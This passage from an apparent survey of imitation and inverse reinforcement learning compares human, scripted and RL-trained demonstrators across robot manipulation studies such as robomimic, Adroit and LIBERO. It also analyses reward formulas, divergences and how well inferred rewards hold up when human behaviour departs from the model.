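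Gandhi and colleagues also tried to prevent conflicts during recording. Participants in the "informed" condition first watched five demonstrations in the original operator's style. As they recorded their own, an indicator turned green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the steps were completely incompatible, the system rejected the demonstration and replayed the worst parts next to a similar demonstration from the original operator.

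On the round-nut task, 16 people were randomly assigned to record demonstrations with or without feedback. Six of the eight who received feedback improved on the original policy, compared with one of the eight who did not. The average success rate was 15.7% with feedback and 9.6% without it. On the hammer task and on a task with a real robot arm, the same four people recorded first without feedback and then with it, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

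The real-robot task shows that a conflict need not come from a lack of skill. The robot had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate, and the original operator always tilted the pan forwards. Without guidance, some participants tilted it sideways. Their demonstrations were shorter on average than the original ones (264 steps versus 307), so a quality measure based on speed would have ranked them higher. Adding them cut the policy's success rate from 60% to 30%. With feedback, the same people gave demonstrations that raised it to 85%.

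Letting people correct the policy may avoid much of the conflict. In a small follow-up on the round-nut task, operators watched the robot and took over only when it seemed stuck or about to make a mistake. All the retrained policies did better than the original. Gandhi and colleagues point out that feedback helped three of the four operators, but the average success rate was 25.7% both with and without it.

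The compatibility score measures agreement with the first operator, including that operator's mistakes and preferences. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of someone who pours milk before cereal. If the first operator poured the cereal first, the system would steer everyone else towards doing the same. This may be acceptable for imitation when the order doesn't matter. In an IRL experiment, the feedback would train participants to hide the preferences that the method is supposed to infer. The researcher should therefore record people without this feedback and keep the operators' data separate.

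## Adversarial imitation with machine and human demonstrations

The Adroit door and hammer tasks come with demonstrations from people and from an RL-trained expert, so researchers can compare the two kinds of demonstrator on the same task. Orsini and colleagues did this for adversarial imitation learning, as part of a study in which they trained more than 500,000 agents. Several settings that worked best with synthetic demonstrations did not work best with human ones. The study measured the return of the learned policies, so its results are evidence about imitation but do not show whether a method infers the right reward.

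### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable settings, including the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward, the discriminator's input and network size, and the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy. They ran it on ten datasets: five from SAC experts on simulated walking and running robots, three from RL-trained experts on the Adroit pen, door and hammer tasks, and two from people on the door and hammer tasks. As far as they knew, nobody had solved these tasks by imitation from the human data before.

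In their first experiment, they chose random values for 57 settings in each run and trained over 120,000 agents. They then dropped the options that clearly did badly and trained over 250,000 more agents, or about 25,000 per dataset. Most of their conclusions come from this second experiment. Varying all the settings together takes a lot of computation, but it avoids the common mistake of judging one setting while the others stay fixed. For example, some ways of regularising the discriminator worked well only when the discriminator learned very slowly, so a study with one fixed learning rate could have ranked them wrongly.

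They evaluated each agent ten times during training, over 50 episodes each time, and averaged the ten results. An agent that learns quickly therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same level late. For each option they report the 95th percentile of the scores, on the usual scale from a random policy (0) to the demonstrator (1). Someone who tries 13 random configurations has about an even chance that at least one reaches this percentile, since 0.95¹³ is 0.51. A modest amount of tuning can therefore achieve the reported scores.

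### What changed with human data

The table compares results only on the door and hammer tasks, so both kinds of demonstrator have the same tasks. As before, D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrator.

| Design choice | Best with synthetic demonstrations | Best with human demonstrations | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | ln D − ln(1 − D), from AIRL | −ln(1 − D), from GAIL | The learner cannot match the human data exactly |
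| Discriminator input | States and actions | States without actions | The learner has to move at a different speed |
| Discriminator training | Larger networks, less need for regularisation | Smaller networks, lower learning rates, more regularisation | Human data have more quirks to memorise |

The first two suspected causes come from the way the recordings end. People decided for themselves when the task was complete, which amounts to having an extra action that stops the episode. The learner has no such action, and its episodes always last 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues mention that some human demonstrations were longer than that. (This suggests that their copy of the data did not have the cuts at step 200 that might explain the extra episodes in TensorFlow's catalogue.)

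The learner has to move about 1.35 times as fast as the human demonstrators to fit an average human door episode of 269 steps into 200. Its hand can pass through the same positions, but it has to take different actions to reach them. A discriminator that receives the actions can use this difference to recognise the learner, and the learner can't remove the difference without running out of time. A discriminator that receives only positions has less information to distinguish the learner from the humans.

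This explanation could be tested by comparing discriminators that receive single states with ones that receive pairs of consecutive states. Pairs also reveal speed, so if the explanation is right, discriminators that receive them should do worse on human data. Orsini and colleagues tried both inputs but did not use the comparison to check their explanation. They single out the door task when they say that ignoring the demonstrator's actions is better, so the evidence for this reversal may come mainly from that task.

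The third difference is that a large discriminator can overfit to human demonstrations, learning to recognise one operator's tremor or pauses and labelling everything else as the learner's work. The learner then gets a low reward however well it opens the door. A shortage of data is probably not the cause, since after thinning, 11 human demonstrations of average length would leave about 148 pairs, compared with 110 from 11 synthetic demonstrations of 200 steps.

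The best type of regularisation also differed between synthetic and human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues fixed the other settings at good values and trained 30 agents per variant. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change when its input changes slightly, was one of the best regularisers on every synthetic dataset, but PUGAIL did better on both human datasets. PUGAIL allows for the possibility that some of the learner's behaviour is already as good as the demonstrator's, rather than treating all of it as wrong.

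All three changes reduce the pressure on the learner to remove differences that it may be unable to remove, so they may all address the same problem. The analysis doesn't settle this, because it examines most settings one at a time while the others vary at random. For example, a learner with a small, well-regularised discriminator might not also need the GAIL reward. Orsini and colleagues released their raw results, so other researchers can look for such combinations.

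### Two rewards and two divergences

To explain the first reversal, Orsini and colleagues compare what the two rewards make the learner minimise. Let E be the share of its time that the demonstrator spends in a state and π the share that the learner spends there. An ideal discriminator outputs D = E/(E + π), so the two rewards become

ln D − ln(1 − D) = ln(E/π)

−ln(1 − D) = ln(1 + E/π).

If the demonstrator visits a state ten times as often as the learner does, the AIRL reward is 2.30 and the GAIL reward is 2.40. If the learner visits it ten times as often as the demonstrator, the rewards are −2.30 and 0.10. If the demonstrator never visits it, they are minus infinity and 0. The two rewards are therefore nearly equal for states the learner should visit more often, but the AIRL reward is much lower for states the demonstrator rarely visits.

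Averaged over the learner's time, the AIRL reward is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(π‖E) = Σ π ln(π/E),

which has no upper limit. The GAIL reward corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS = ½ Σ π ln(π/M) + ½ Σ E ln(E/M), where M = (π + E)/2.

This is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. (A footnote in Orsini and colleagues' preprint omits the two halves, which would double the limit.)

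If the learner can copy the demonstrator exactly, both divergences fall to zero and the choice between them matters little in theory. If it can't, the two divergences can favor different behavior. Suppose there are two states, "turning the handle" and "everything else", and the demonstrator spends 10% of the time turning the handle. A learner with a different time limit can either skip the handle or spend too long on it, say 30% of its time.

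| Demonstrator's time on the handle | Learner's time on the handle | KL(π‖E) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.154 | 0.032 |
| 0% | 10% | ∞ | 0.036 |

Skipping the handle is closer to the demonstration by KL, even though the door then stays shut, while turning it slowly is closer by JS. The last row swaps the demonstrator and learner from the first row. This leaves JS unchanged but makes KL infinite, because the learner does something that the demonstrator never does.

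Orsini and colleagues suspect that the limit on JS helps with human data because it keeps the penalty for failing to visit a state finite. But that penalty is also finite under KL, as the first row shows. KL is infinite only when the learner visits a state the demonstrator never visits, so their explanation has to rest on things the learner does and people don't. In these tasks, for example, a person ends the recording after opening the door, but the learner has to keep acting until step 200, and the demonstrations contain no examples of what to do in that time.

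The infinite penalty is also theoretical, since it requires a perfect discriminator. At D = 0.001, the AIRL reward is still much lower than the GAIL reward (−6.9 versus 0.001). The GAIL reward's bias towards long episodes can't explain the reversal, because all learners' episodes on the door and hammer tasks have the same length.

The FAIRL reward could have provided a further check because it minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, Σ E ln(E/π), which does become infinite when the learner never visits a state that the demonstrator visits. But FAIRL did so badly in the first experiment that Orsini and colleagues left it out of the second. They suspect a numerical problem caused by an exponential term that can become very large.

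### Are the differences due to people?

The synthetic and human demonstrators differed greatly in skill. The returns that Orsini and colleagues use as a score of 1 are below.

| Task | RL-trained expert | Human demonstrations | Human return as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 2,882 | 796 | 28% |
| Hammer | 12,794 | 3,071 | 24% |

A policy with a return of 796 on the door task therefore scores 1 if it learned from people and about 0.28 if it learned from the RL-trained expert, leaving aside the return of a random policy. The scores are useful for ranking settings within a dataset but not for comparing the two datasets. The gap also means the best settings may have changed because the human demonstrations were worse, not because people produced them. A comparison with an equally weak synthetic demonstrator could help separate these two explanations.

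Orsini and colleagues also report that agents trained on human data often scored above 1. The scoring makes this possible, although an imitator should not normally beat its demonstrator by much. The door environment gives the most reward when the door is fully open, and Orsini and colleagues note that a person might stop slightly before that. A learner that pushes the door all the way and leaves it there keeps collecting reward until step 200.

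The learner scores well by doing something that people did not demonstrate, and the GAIL reward penalizes this less than the AIRL reward does. Part of the GAIL reward's advantage on human data may therefore come from the time limit and the scoring rule. A synthetic expert that stopped as soon as the door was nearly open might produce the same result, even if it chose its actions in a completely different way from a person.

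Some of the hammer demonstrations had a low return, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that these were failures. They couldn't easily replay them to check, because the dataset contains the observations but not the full simulator state. In a set of 11 demonstrations, three failures would make up more than a quarter of the data.

Half a million agents allow a precise comparison of settings on these two human datasets, but training more agents would not show whether the results hold on others. The experiment does show that a ranking from synthetic demonstrations can fail on human ones. Finding out how often that happens, and whether human choice is the reason, would take more tasks and better-matched demonstrators. Orsini and colleagues themselves say it is hard to draw general conclusions from two environments.

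Orsini and colleagues nevertheless concluded that artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human data. They state this in the abstract of their June 2021 preprint but not in the abstract of the NeurIPS conference version, which ends by mentioning "the most surprising findings". The introduction and the section on human data in the conference version keep the claim almost word for word. Its main text no longer includes the table that matched rewards to divergences or the footnote on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

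Léonard Hussenot, one of three equal contributors to the study, returned to it in his doctoral thesis, *Apprenticeship Learning* (2022). The thesis retains a section on whether synthetic demonstrations are a good proxy for human ones. In the abstract, he mentions only differences between imitating the two. He is more critical of adversarial imitation, and attributes its brittleness to its mathematical formulation, in which two networks train against each other. He proposes a non-adversarial alternative that minimises an upper bound on an optimal-transport distance, which measures how much one would have to move the learner's behaviour to turn it into the demonstrator's.

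Hussenot also studied how to choose settings without access to the reward, as anyone with only human demonstrations must. Orsini and colleagues could see that the GAIL reward did better on human data because the simulator scored every policy. Without such a score, a researcher would probably start from settings that others had tuned on synthetic experts. If those settings are wrong for human data, the researcher might not find out during training.

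### Later work on human control data

Some later studies also found that standard imitation methods worked poorly with human demonstrations. None of those discussed here repeated the comparison of reward formulas, discriminator inputs and discriminator sizes, so they do not confirm the reversals.

In *Goal-based Self-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Kuang, Manso and Vogiatzis (2025) come closest to comparing demonstrators. Their tasks have a different goal in each episode, such as turning a block in a robot hand to a given orientation. The learner's reward combines the discriminator's output with the true reward, an advantage that imitation learners usually don't have. They compared their method with Goal-GAIL, a version of GAIL for tasks with many goals, and with ordinary reinforcement learning.

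In the first series of tests, partly trained RL agents provided the demonstrations. On the block task, Goal-GAIL learned at about the same speed as the new method. In the second series, a person controlled the hand through a motion sensor and provided 200 successful demonstrations. Goal-GAIL learned faster than plain reinforcement learning in the middle of training but ended up below it, and the new method beat Goal-GAIL by a wide margin.

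The person held the goal orientation for 24% of an episode on average, compared with 85% for a well-trained RL agent, and mostly demonstrated small rotations. Kuang and colleagues think such demonstrations help at first but become less useful once the learner moves on to larger rotations. Their method therefore adds some of the learner's own successes to the demonstrations. For each success, it finds the demonstration with the most similar start and goal, and adds the new episode if it earned a higher return or if no demonstration was similar enough.

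These results support the warning that a method's advantage can depend on the demonstrator. They don't isolate the effect of human control, since the two block tasks ran in different simulators, with 400 synthetic demonstrations in one and 200 human demonstrations in the other. Kuang and colleagues also used a single reward formula and always included actions in the discriminator's input.

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, avoid the discriminator altogether. They first train a policy q by behavioural cloning and then give the learner the reward

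α[log q(a|s) − log p(a|s)],

where p is a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. This is close to the construction that Rawat and Rust used to show that a high return does not imply a correct reward. Watson and colleagues make it useful by designing the network so that q approaches p in unfamiliar states. The reward there is about zero, while in familiar states it is positive for demonstrated actions and negative for others, so the learner has a reason to return to situations it has seen in the demonstrations.

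On the Adroit tasks, methods that train a reward and a policy against each other performed poorly even with synthetic demonstrations. Watson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation that is unstable without careful tuning. If adversarial imitation fails on human Adroit data, the cause could therefore be the task rather than the human demonstrators.

Watson and colleagues then moved to three robomimic tasks with human demonstrations of mixed quality, but their reward did not suit these tasks at first. An episode can end when the robot succeeds, and the reward was typically positive, so the learner could earn more by delaying success. For example, a learner that gets 0.69 per step collects about 14 if it succeeds at step 20 and 69 if it delays until step 100. They subtracted a constant to make the reward negative, which favours finishing quickly.

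The GAIL reward, which did best on Orsini and colleagues' human data, is also always positive. This caused no such problem on the door and hammer tasks because the learner's episodes had a fixed length. On tasks that end with success, the GAIL reward could do worse than a negative reward even if people provide all the demonstrations. The reversal in reward formulas is therefore not a general rule for human data, and how episodes end may matter as much as who provides the demonstrations.

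A different response to human data is to stop assuming that people try to do as well as possible. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, assume that people stop at a result they find acceptable, and train the learner to beat each demonstration by a margin on every cost. In a lunar-landing game, the costs include the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. For each cost, the penalty is the larger of zero and

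α(learner's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1,

where α sets the margin. With α = 2, a learner that lands 0.8 metres from the pad when the person landed 1 metre away still gets a penalty of 0.6. At 0.5 metres the penalty is zero. A learner with no penalty on any cost is at least as good as the person under every weighting of the costs, so nobody has to infer the weights. This gives a better policy without identifying what the person wanted.

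Shah, Agadakos and colleagues report that their baseline imitation methods seemed unable to learn from human demonstrations of this game. That fits the warning about synthetic experts, but because whole methods failed, the result doesn't show which reward formula or discriminator would have worked.

Researchers still test adversarial methods on simulated walking robots. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses 64 expert trajectories each for Hopper, Walker and the humanoid. These almost certainly came from a program, since a person could hardly control all the joints of a simulated humanoid at once. The new method needed about 60,000 steps of practice on Hopper, compared with about 210,000 for an earlier one. This is a clear gain in efficiency on synthetic demonstrations, but the results don't show whether it would hold for human ones.

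## Robot manipulation with machine and human demonstrations

Experiments with robot arms usually measure how often a learned policy completes the task. Those that compare human and machine demonstrators test behavioural cloning or offline reinforcement learning, not IRL, so they can't show whether a method would infer the right reward. They can show whether the method that does better on machine data also does better on human data. They also help identify which features of a demonstrator's behaviour make learning harder, and an IRL method using the same recordings would have to handle those features too.

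### Cloning against offline reinforcement learning

The robomimic datasets include human and machine demonstrations of moving a can from one bin to another. To make the machine data, Mandlekar and colleagues trained a SAC policy for 7.2 million steps and recorded 300 episodes from each of 13 checkpoints. Most checkpoints never succeeded, and the last few succeeded 70–80% of the time, so the machine data came from a mixture of mostly failing policies rather than a single expert. The human data consisted of 200 demonstrations from one skilled operator and 300 from six operators of varying skill.

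One of the offline methods was batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which uses the recorded rewards. It learns an estimate of Q and a model of the demonstrator's actions. In each state it samples 100 actions from the model and takes the one with the highest estimated Q. Sampling from the model keeps it close to the recorded actions, which matters because its Q estimates for other actions may be much too high. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) addresses the same problem by lowering the Q estimates of actions that the recordings don't contain.

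The table gives success rates in percent for the can task and for placing a nut on a rod, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Can, machine | Can, one operator | Can, six operators | Nut, one operator | Nut, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 64.7 | 95.3 | 86.0 | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| BC with memory | 68.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| BCQ | 75.3 | 88.7 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
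| CQL | 1.3 | 38.0 | 22.0 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

On the can task, BCQ beat cloning by 10.6 percentage points with machine data but lost to it by 6.6 points with the skilled operator's data. Both methods did better with the skilled operator's data, but cloning improved more, which reversed the ranking. BCQ's success rate rose from 75.3% to 88.7%, while cloning's rose from 64.7% to 95.3%.

This is probably because rewards help most when the recordings include failures. Cloning copies successful and failed episodes alike, while BCQ can learn to avoid the actions that led to failure. The human operators apparently completed the task in all their ordinary demonstrations, so a reward for success gave BCQ little useful information.

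Comparing two of the other methods tests this idea more cleanly. HBC predicts a state several steps ahead and chooses actions to reach it. IRIS does the same, but proposes several such states and picks the one with the highest estimated value. On machine data for lifting a cube, IRIS succeeded in 96.0% of attempts and HBC in 47.3%. On the nut task, where all the data came from humans, IRIS did slightly worse than HBC (78.7% versus 82.6% with one operator, and 52.7% versus 60.7% with six).

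However, BCQ did worse than cloning on robomimic's paired dataset, even though half of the 200 demonstrations were deliberate failures. BCQ succeeded in 44.7% of attempts and cloning in 64.0%. BCQ may need more than 200 episodes to estimate Q. The machine data for the can task contain 585,000 steps, about 25 times as many as the skilled operator's demonstrations. Repeating the test with 200 machine episodes would show how much of BCQ's advantage came from the amount of data.

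Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning is excellent at learning from flawed machine data but much worse with flawed human data. CQL is an exception, because it almost never succeeded with the machine data for the can task, even though they had tuned it mainly on machine data.

They tuned the other methods separately for each type of data, so poor settings are unlikely to explain why BCQ did worse than cloning on human data. The best settings differed between machine and human data. BCQ has an optional network that shifts each sampled action slightly towards a higher Q. This usually helped on machine data but drastically reduced performance on human data. As with the reversals on Adroit, the setting chosen using synthetic demonstrations would have been wrong for human ones.

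All these success rates are somewhat inflated. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy 40 times during training, with 50 attempts each time, and reported the best result. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 60% throughout, its best result would be about 75%. Someone with a real robot could hardly run 2,000 test attempts for each policy. Choosing the policy by its error on held-out demonstrations, or taking the last one from training, lowered the success rate by 10% to 100% relative to the best.

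### More operators and more memory

On the nut task, the success rate of cloning fell from 78.7% with one operator to 52.7% with six, and that of BCQ fell from 50.0% to 14.0%, although the six operators together gave 100 more demonstrations. Because this change added less skilled operators as well as more people, Mandlekar and colleagues trained on each pair of operators separately, with 100 demonstrations per pair.

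| Operators (nut task) | Average steps | BC (%) | BC with memory (%) | BCQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experienced | 185 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Two adequate | 265 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 6.7 |
| Two inexperienced | 357 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 |

Skill clearly matters. It is harder to tell whether the number of people also matters, because even the experienced pair was slower than the single operator, who averaged 151 steps.

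Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's lowered the success rate of cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%. It raised the success rate from 66.0% to 73.3% for cloning with memory, which uses a recurrent network to carry information from one step to the next. The success rates don't show whether memory helped the policy get through pauses or tell the operators apart.

Memory added 25 points on the nut task with demonstrations from six operators and 5 points with demonstrations from one. On the machine data, it added 4 points on the can task and 5 on the cube task, so a researcher with only machine data might have decided that memory wasn't worth adding.

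### Tasks that reinforcement learning could not solve

Robomimic has machine data for only two of its five simulated tasks, the cube and the can, because reinforcement learning couldn't solve the other three even after substantial tuning. Those three were also the hardest, and memory made its largest difference on one of them, in which two arms pass a hammer between them. Using data from skilled operators, cloning succeeded in 17.3% of attempts at this task without memory and 71.3% with it. A benchmark made only from RL-trained policies could not have included this result.

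The last task was to assemble a frame and hang a wrench on it. Adding memory lowered the success rate from 29.3% to 19.3% when the policy received exact object positions, but raised it from 20.0% to 67.3% when the policy had to use camera images.

More recent projects have trained RL policies on harder manipulation tasks, often with human help. In *Beyond Human Demonstrations*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained policies on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks with written instructions. Each policy first learned to imitate a few human demonstrations and was then improved with RL. In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies on a real robot, with people intervening during training. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small policies to correct the actions of a large model that could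 already attempt the tasks. Human input may therefore have influenced how the resulting machine demonstrators behave.

A script can also solve tasks where reinforcement learning fails. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) tested a policy on 57 altered LIBERO tasks, and it never succeeded on 27 of them. After further reinforcement learning, the success rate was still zero on 17 of the 27, because the policy received a reward only for success and never earned one. When they first trained the policy on 50 scripted demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate to about 97%.

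### A script that was much worse than people

Kingetsu and colleagues also compared scripted and human demonstrations on 29 original LIBERO tasks, with 50 successful demonstrations per task in each set. The learner was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually train such a model on many robots and tasks, then fine-tune it by training it further on the task at hand. Here the fine-tuning was a form of behavioural cloning.

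The model succeeded in 97.7% of attempts with human demonstrations and 56.7% with scripted ones, which suggests that machine demonstrations are not always easier to imitate.

The script used the simulator's exact object positions to plan a grasp and a series of waypoints. A controller then moved the arm through them, and a language model revised the plan after failures. No part of this teacher learned the tasks by reinforcement learning, so the result provides little evidence about RL-trained experts.

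The controller often sent movement commands at or near the maximum, which Kingetsu and colleagues call saturation. The arm also moved with more jerk, a measure of how quickly acceleration changes, than it did in human demonstrations. In the ten tasks about spatial relations, these two measures separated scripted from human episodes almost perfectly.

Kingetsu and colleagues then limited the controller to human speeds and regenerated the demonstrations. The first four rows below give the median episode for the spatial tasks.

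| Measure | Original script | Slower script | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a saturated command | 15.8% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Jerk | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Model's prediction error before fine-tuning | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Length in steps | 124 | 153 | 123 |
| Success rate after fine-tuning | 55.3% | 60.2% | 97.8% |

The change removed all the saturation and about two thirds of the excess jerk, but narrowed the 42.5-point gap in success rate between scripted and human data by only 4.9 points. This gain is uncertain because the success rate with the original script had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across three training runs.

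Pretraining may give human data an advantage, because vision-language-action models learn mostly from robots under human control and may therefore learn human movements more easily. Before fine-tuning, the model's prediction error was higher on the original scripted movements than on human data. With the slower script, the error fell slightly below the value for human data, but the success rate barely changed. Unfamiliar movements, at least as this error measures them, therefore can't explain most of the gap.

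Lack of variety is also an unlikely cause, since scripted and human paths for the same task varied by about the same amount. The choice of grasp may matter more. On the tasks that vary the object, most of the gap came from three box-shaped objects that were awkward to grasp from above, as the script required. The script also used exact positions, which the learner had to infer from images, and this may have made the script's actions harder to copy.

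Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning nearly eliminated the 41-point difference between the demonstrators. It raised the average success rate of the policy trained on scripted data to 96.0% and left the policy trained on human data almost unchanged at 97.4%. A paper that reported only these final policies would not have shown the earlier difference. The scripted-data policy still sent as many saturated commands as before, so it didn't have to move like a person to succeed.

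### RL-trained demonstrators that did better than people

In *Beyond Human Demonstrations*, RL-trained policies provided 50 demonstrations per LIBERO task, the same number as in the human dataset. Yang, Wei and colleagues used Gaussian policies, which draw each action from a bell curve, and diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a short sequence of actions remains. Diffusion policies tend to give smoother movement.

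They fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on each dataset. Success rates averaged 76.6% with human data, 69.3% with data from the Gaussian policies and 81.9% with data from the diffusion policies. The two kinds of RL-trained demonstrator pursued the same reward, but their results differed more from each other than from the human result. It is therefore hard to draw conclusions about machine demonstrators in general from a single RL-trained expert.

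Yang, Wei and colleagues attribute the success of the diffusion data to its consistency. Their diffusion policies repeated nearly the same movements each time, with less jerk than people, and never paused. The 4,500 human demonstrations in the largest group of tasks contained 3,007 pauses, when the arm was almost still and the gripper didn't change.

The size of this advantage depends on how well the learner does with human data, and published results for LIBERO differ widely. The table compares success rates in percent on three groups of tasks. Xiao and colleagues' result is their baseline, before they added their own data.

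| Study and learner | Data | Spatial | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingetsu and colleagues, π0.5 | Human | 97.8 | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| Kingetsu and colleagues, π0.5 | Scripted | 55.3 | 69.8 | 45.1 |
| Yang, Wei and colleagues, π0 | Human | 73.4 | 92.0 | 83.2 |
| Yang, Wei and colleagues, π0 | Gaussian RL | 80.4 | 61.8 | 82.4 |
| Yang, Wei and colleagues, π0 | Diffusion RL | 83.4 | 99.0 | 83.8 |
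| Xiao and colleagues, π0 | Standard fine-tuning | 95.2 | 97.6 | 87.4 |

In the same study, models trained on the diffusion data scored 10 points higher on the spatial tasks than models trained on the human data. The π0 baseline from Xiao and colleagues scored 12 points higher still. This doesn't refute the comparison, because the studies trained their models differently, but it raises the possibility that consistent data are quicker to learn from, and that more thorough training on human data would reduce or remove their advantage.

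The evidence from real robots also favours RL-trained demonstrators, at least for precise work. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two models to do tasks such as plugging in USB and Ethernet connectors, which needs sub-millimetre accuracy. With the same number of successful demonstrations, success rates were up to 40% higher with RL data than with human data. It took 6 to 10 times as many human demonstrations to match the results from RL data. On precise insertion, the success rate reached 100% with RL data but levelled off at 90% with human data.

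Xu and colleagues suggest that people are harder to copy than reinforcement learning (RL) policies partly because people see the scene from a different viewpoint than the learner and remember what has happened. The RL policies used the same wrist camera as the learner, although they also received force measurements. Xu and colleagues chose tasks that RL could master, so their results don't show that RL data would be better on tasks where RL performs poorly.

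### Consistent or varied demonstrations?

An RL-trained expert's demonstrations are consistent, but Xiao and colleagues warn that they contain few recoveries from mistakes. To collect some, they let the original model control the robot for a random number of steps before the expert took over. With the same amount of data, this method led to higher success on the trained tasks than human demonstrations did. After training on a tenth of 90 tasks, the model also succeeded in 24.4% of attempts at the others.

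Varied demonstrations may also help a model learn new tasks. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning usually settled on one way of doing a task. They sorted human demonstrations into three patterns, trained a policy to imitate each one, and improved all three policies with reinforcement learning. Average distances between the resulting paths were 2.5 times as large as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

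They then pretrained two models on either varied or ordinary RL data, in equal amounts, and briefly fine-tuned them on human demonstrations of new tasks. The varied data raised the average success rate from 13.5% to 16.5% for π0 and from 9.4% to 16.7% for OpenVLA, an open-source model. The experiment didn't include a model pretrained on the original human data, so it can't show whether the machine data were better than the human data.

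The two projects mostly measured different things, which may be why the preference for varied data seems to contradict *Beyond Human Demonstrations*. Yang, Wei and colleagues obtained their main results on tasks that the demonstrations covered, where one reliable method is enough. When they tested unseen tasks, human data led to success in 1.5% of attempts, diffusion data in 2.1% and a mixture in 5.2%. The mixture may have done better because it was more varied, or because it was larger.

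Varied demonstrations would have a separate benefit for IRL, because they can give more evidence about the reward. In one LIBERO task, the robot can turn a book either clockwise or counterclockwise to fit it into a holder. If the expert always turns it clockwise, its behaviour fits both a reward that treats the two directions equally and one that penalises turning counterclockwise. Demonstrations of both turns would be evidence against the penalty, provided the method assumes that all the demonstrators want the same thing.

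## Testing reward inference on real people

The robot studies measured whether a policy completed its task. To measure whether an inferred reward is correct, researchers need to know the demonstrator's true reward. With people, the closest substitute is to assign them a task. Hong and colleagues did this with a lunar-landing game and calculated how far the inferred reward was from the assigned one. Other researchers have proposed richer models of human behaviour, but have used their human data mainly to test predictions, assistance or imitation.

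### Ten people who crashed the lander

Hong and colleagues first tested simulated walkers with programmed biases on three small grids. A walker could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past squares of lava to a goal worth 3, and its steps went astray 30% of the time. The learner had to infer only the value of the goal, θ, from 64 possible values between 1 and 4. It assumed that the walker was noisily optimal, but some walkers underestimated the chance of slipping and took the dangerous route too readily. Others discounted later rewards too steeply and preferred the waypoint.

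As the biases grew stronger, the walkers' behaviour moved further from the assumed model and the squared error in θ increased, though less than proportionally. This fits the bound that Hong and colleagues had proved. But the range of candidates may explain part of the levelling off. A learner that overestimates the goal can't go above 4, so its squared error can't exceed 1, however overconfident the walker is.

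In the lunar-landing game, θ was the horizontal position of the landing pad, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated pilots were policies trained with SAC. Some misjudged how strongly the thrusters would push them sideways, and others were only partly trained. Again, errors in θ were smaller when the assumed model was closer to the pilot.

Ten people from the researchers' own laboratory and the wider Berkeley AI group played a version with simpler controls. They generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the centre. A learner that assumed good piloting would therefore tend to infer that the pad was closer to the centre than it was.

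Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings, trained one policy on them by behavioural cloning, and used this clone as the demonstrator. The learner's model of the demonstrator chose the clone's action with some probability and a near-optimal pilot's action otherwise. As the probability of choosing the clone's action increased, the error in the inferred position fell. A small mismatch between the model and the demonstrator never caused a large error. Results were similar when they kept the learner's model near-optimal and mixed the two policies in the demonstrator instead.

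Part of this result follows from the design, because increasing the clone's share can only reduce the KL divergence between the blend and the clone. At a share of 50%, the blend gives every action at least half the probability that the clone does, so the divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69, however badly people fly. At 100%, the learner's model is the demonstrator, so the experiment becomes another test on a matched expert. The shares in between are more informative, because the reward error could have stayed high until the match was nearly perfect, but it fell sooner.

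The blend moves towards the clone in every respect at once. A researcher who improves a model of people is unlikely to improve every part of it together. For example, a new model might correctly describe how people misjudge gravity but leave out their reaction time.

Using a clone also removes some of what makes people difficult to model. Suppose half the players always fire the main engine in a certain situation and the other half always fire a side thruster. The clone learns to choose each half the time. Over ten visits to that situation, a player makes the same choice every time, but the clone would do so in only about one of every 500 sets of ten. The clone also acts on the current state alone, so it can't reproduce a player who pauses to think or who changes tactics after a near miss.

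The experiment is therefore evidence about the average mistakes of ten people, as reproduced by a network whose policy fits the mathematics. It doesn't show how well a learner would infer the pad's position from one person's recordings. A direct test would fit the model of human play to nine people's recordings and infer the pad's position from the tenth person's.

### When people misunderstand the controls

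If people crash because they misjudge gravity, a learner could try to infer what they believe about gravity. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) treat a person's actions as nearly optimal for the world the person imagines. Suppose a pilot wants to land 12 metres to the right and believes that each burst of thrust moves the craft 2 metres. The pilot fires six bursts, but each moves it only 1.5 metres, so it lands at 9 metres. An observer who assumes that the pilot understands the thrusters would infer that the target was at 9 metres, while one who knows the pilot's belief would infer that it was at 12.

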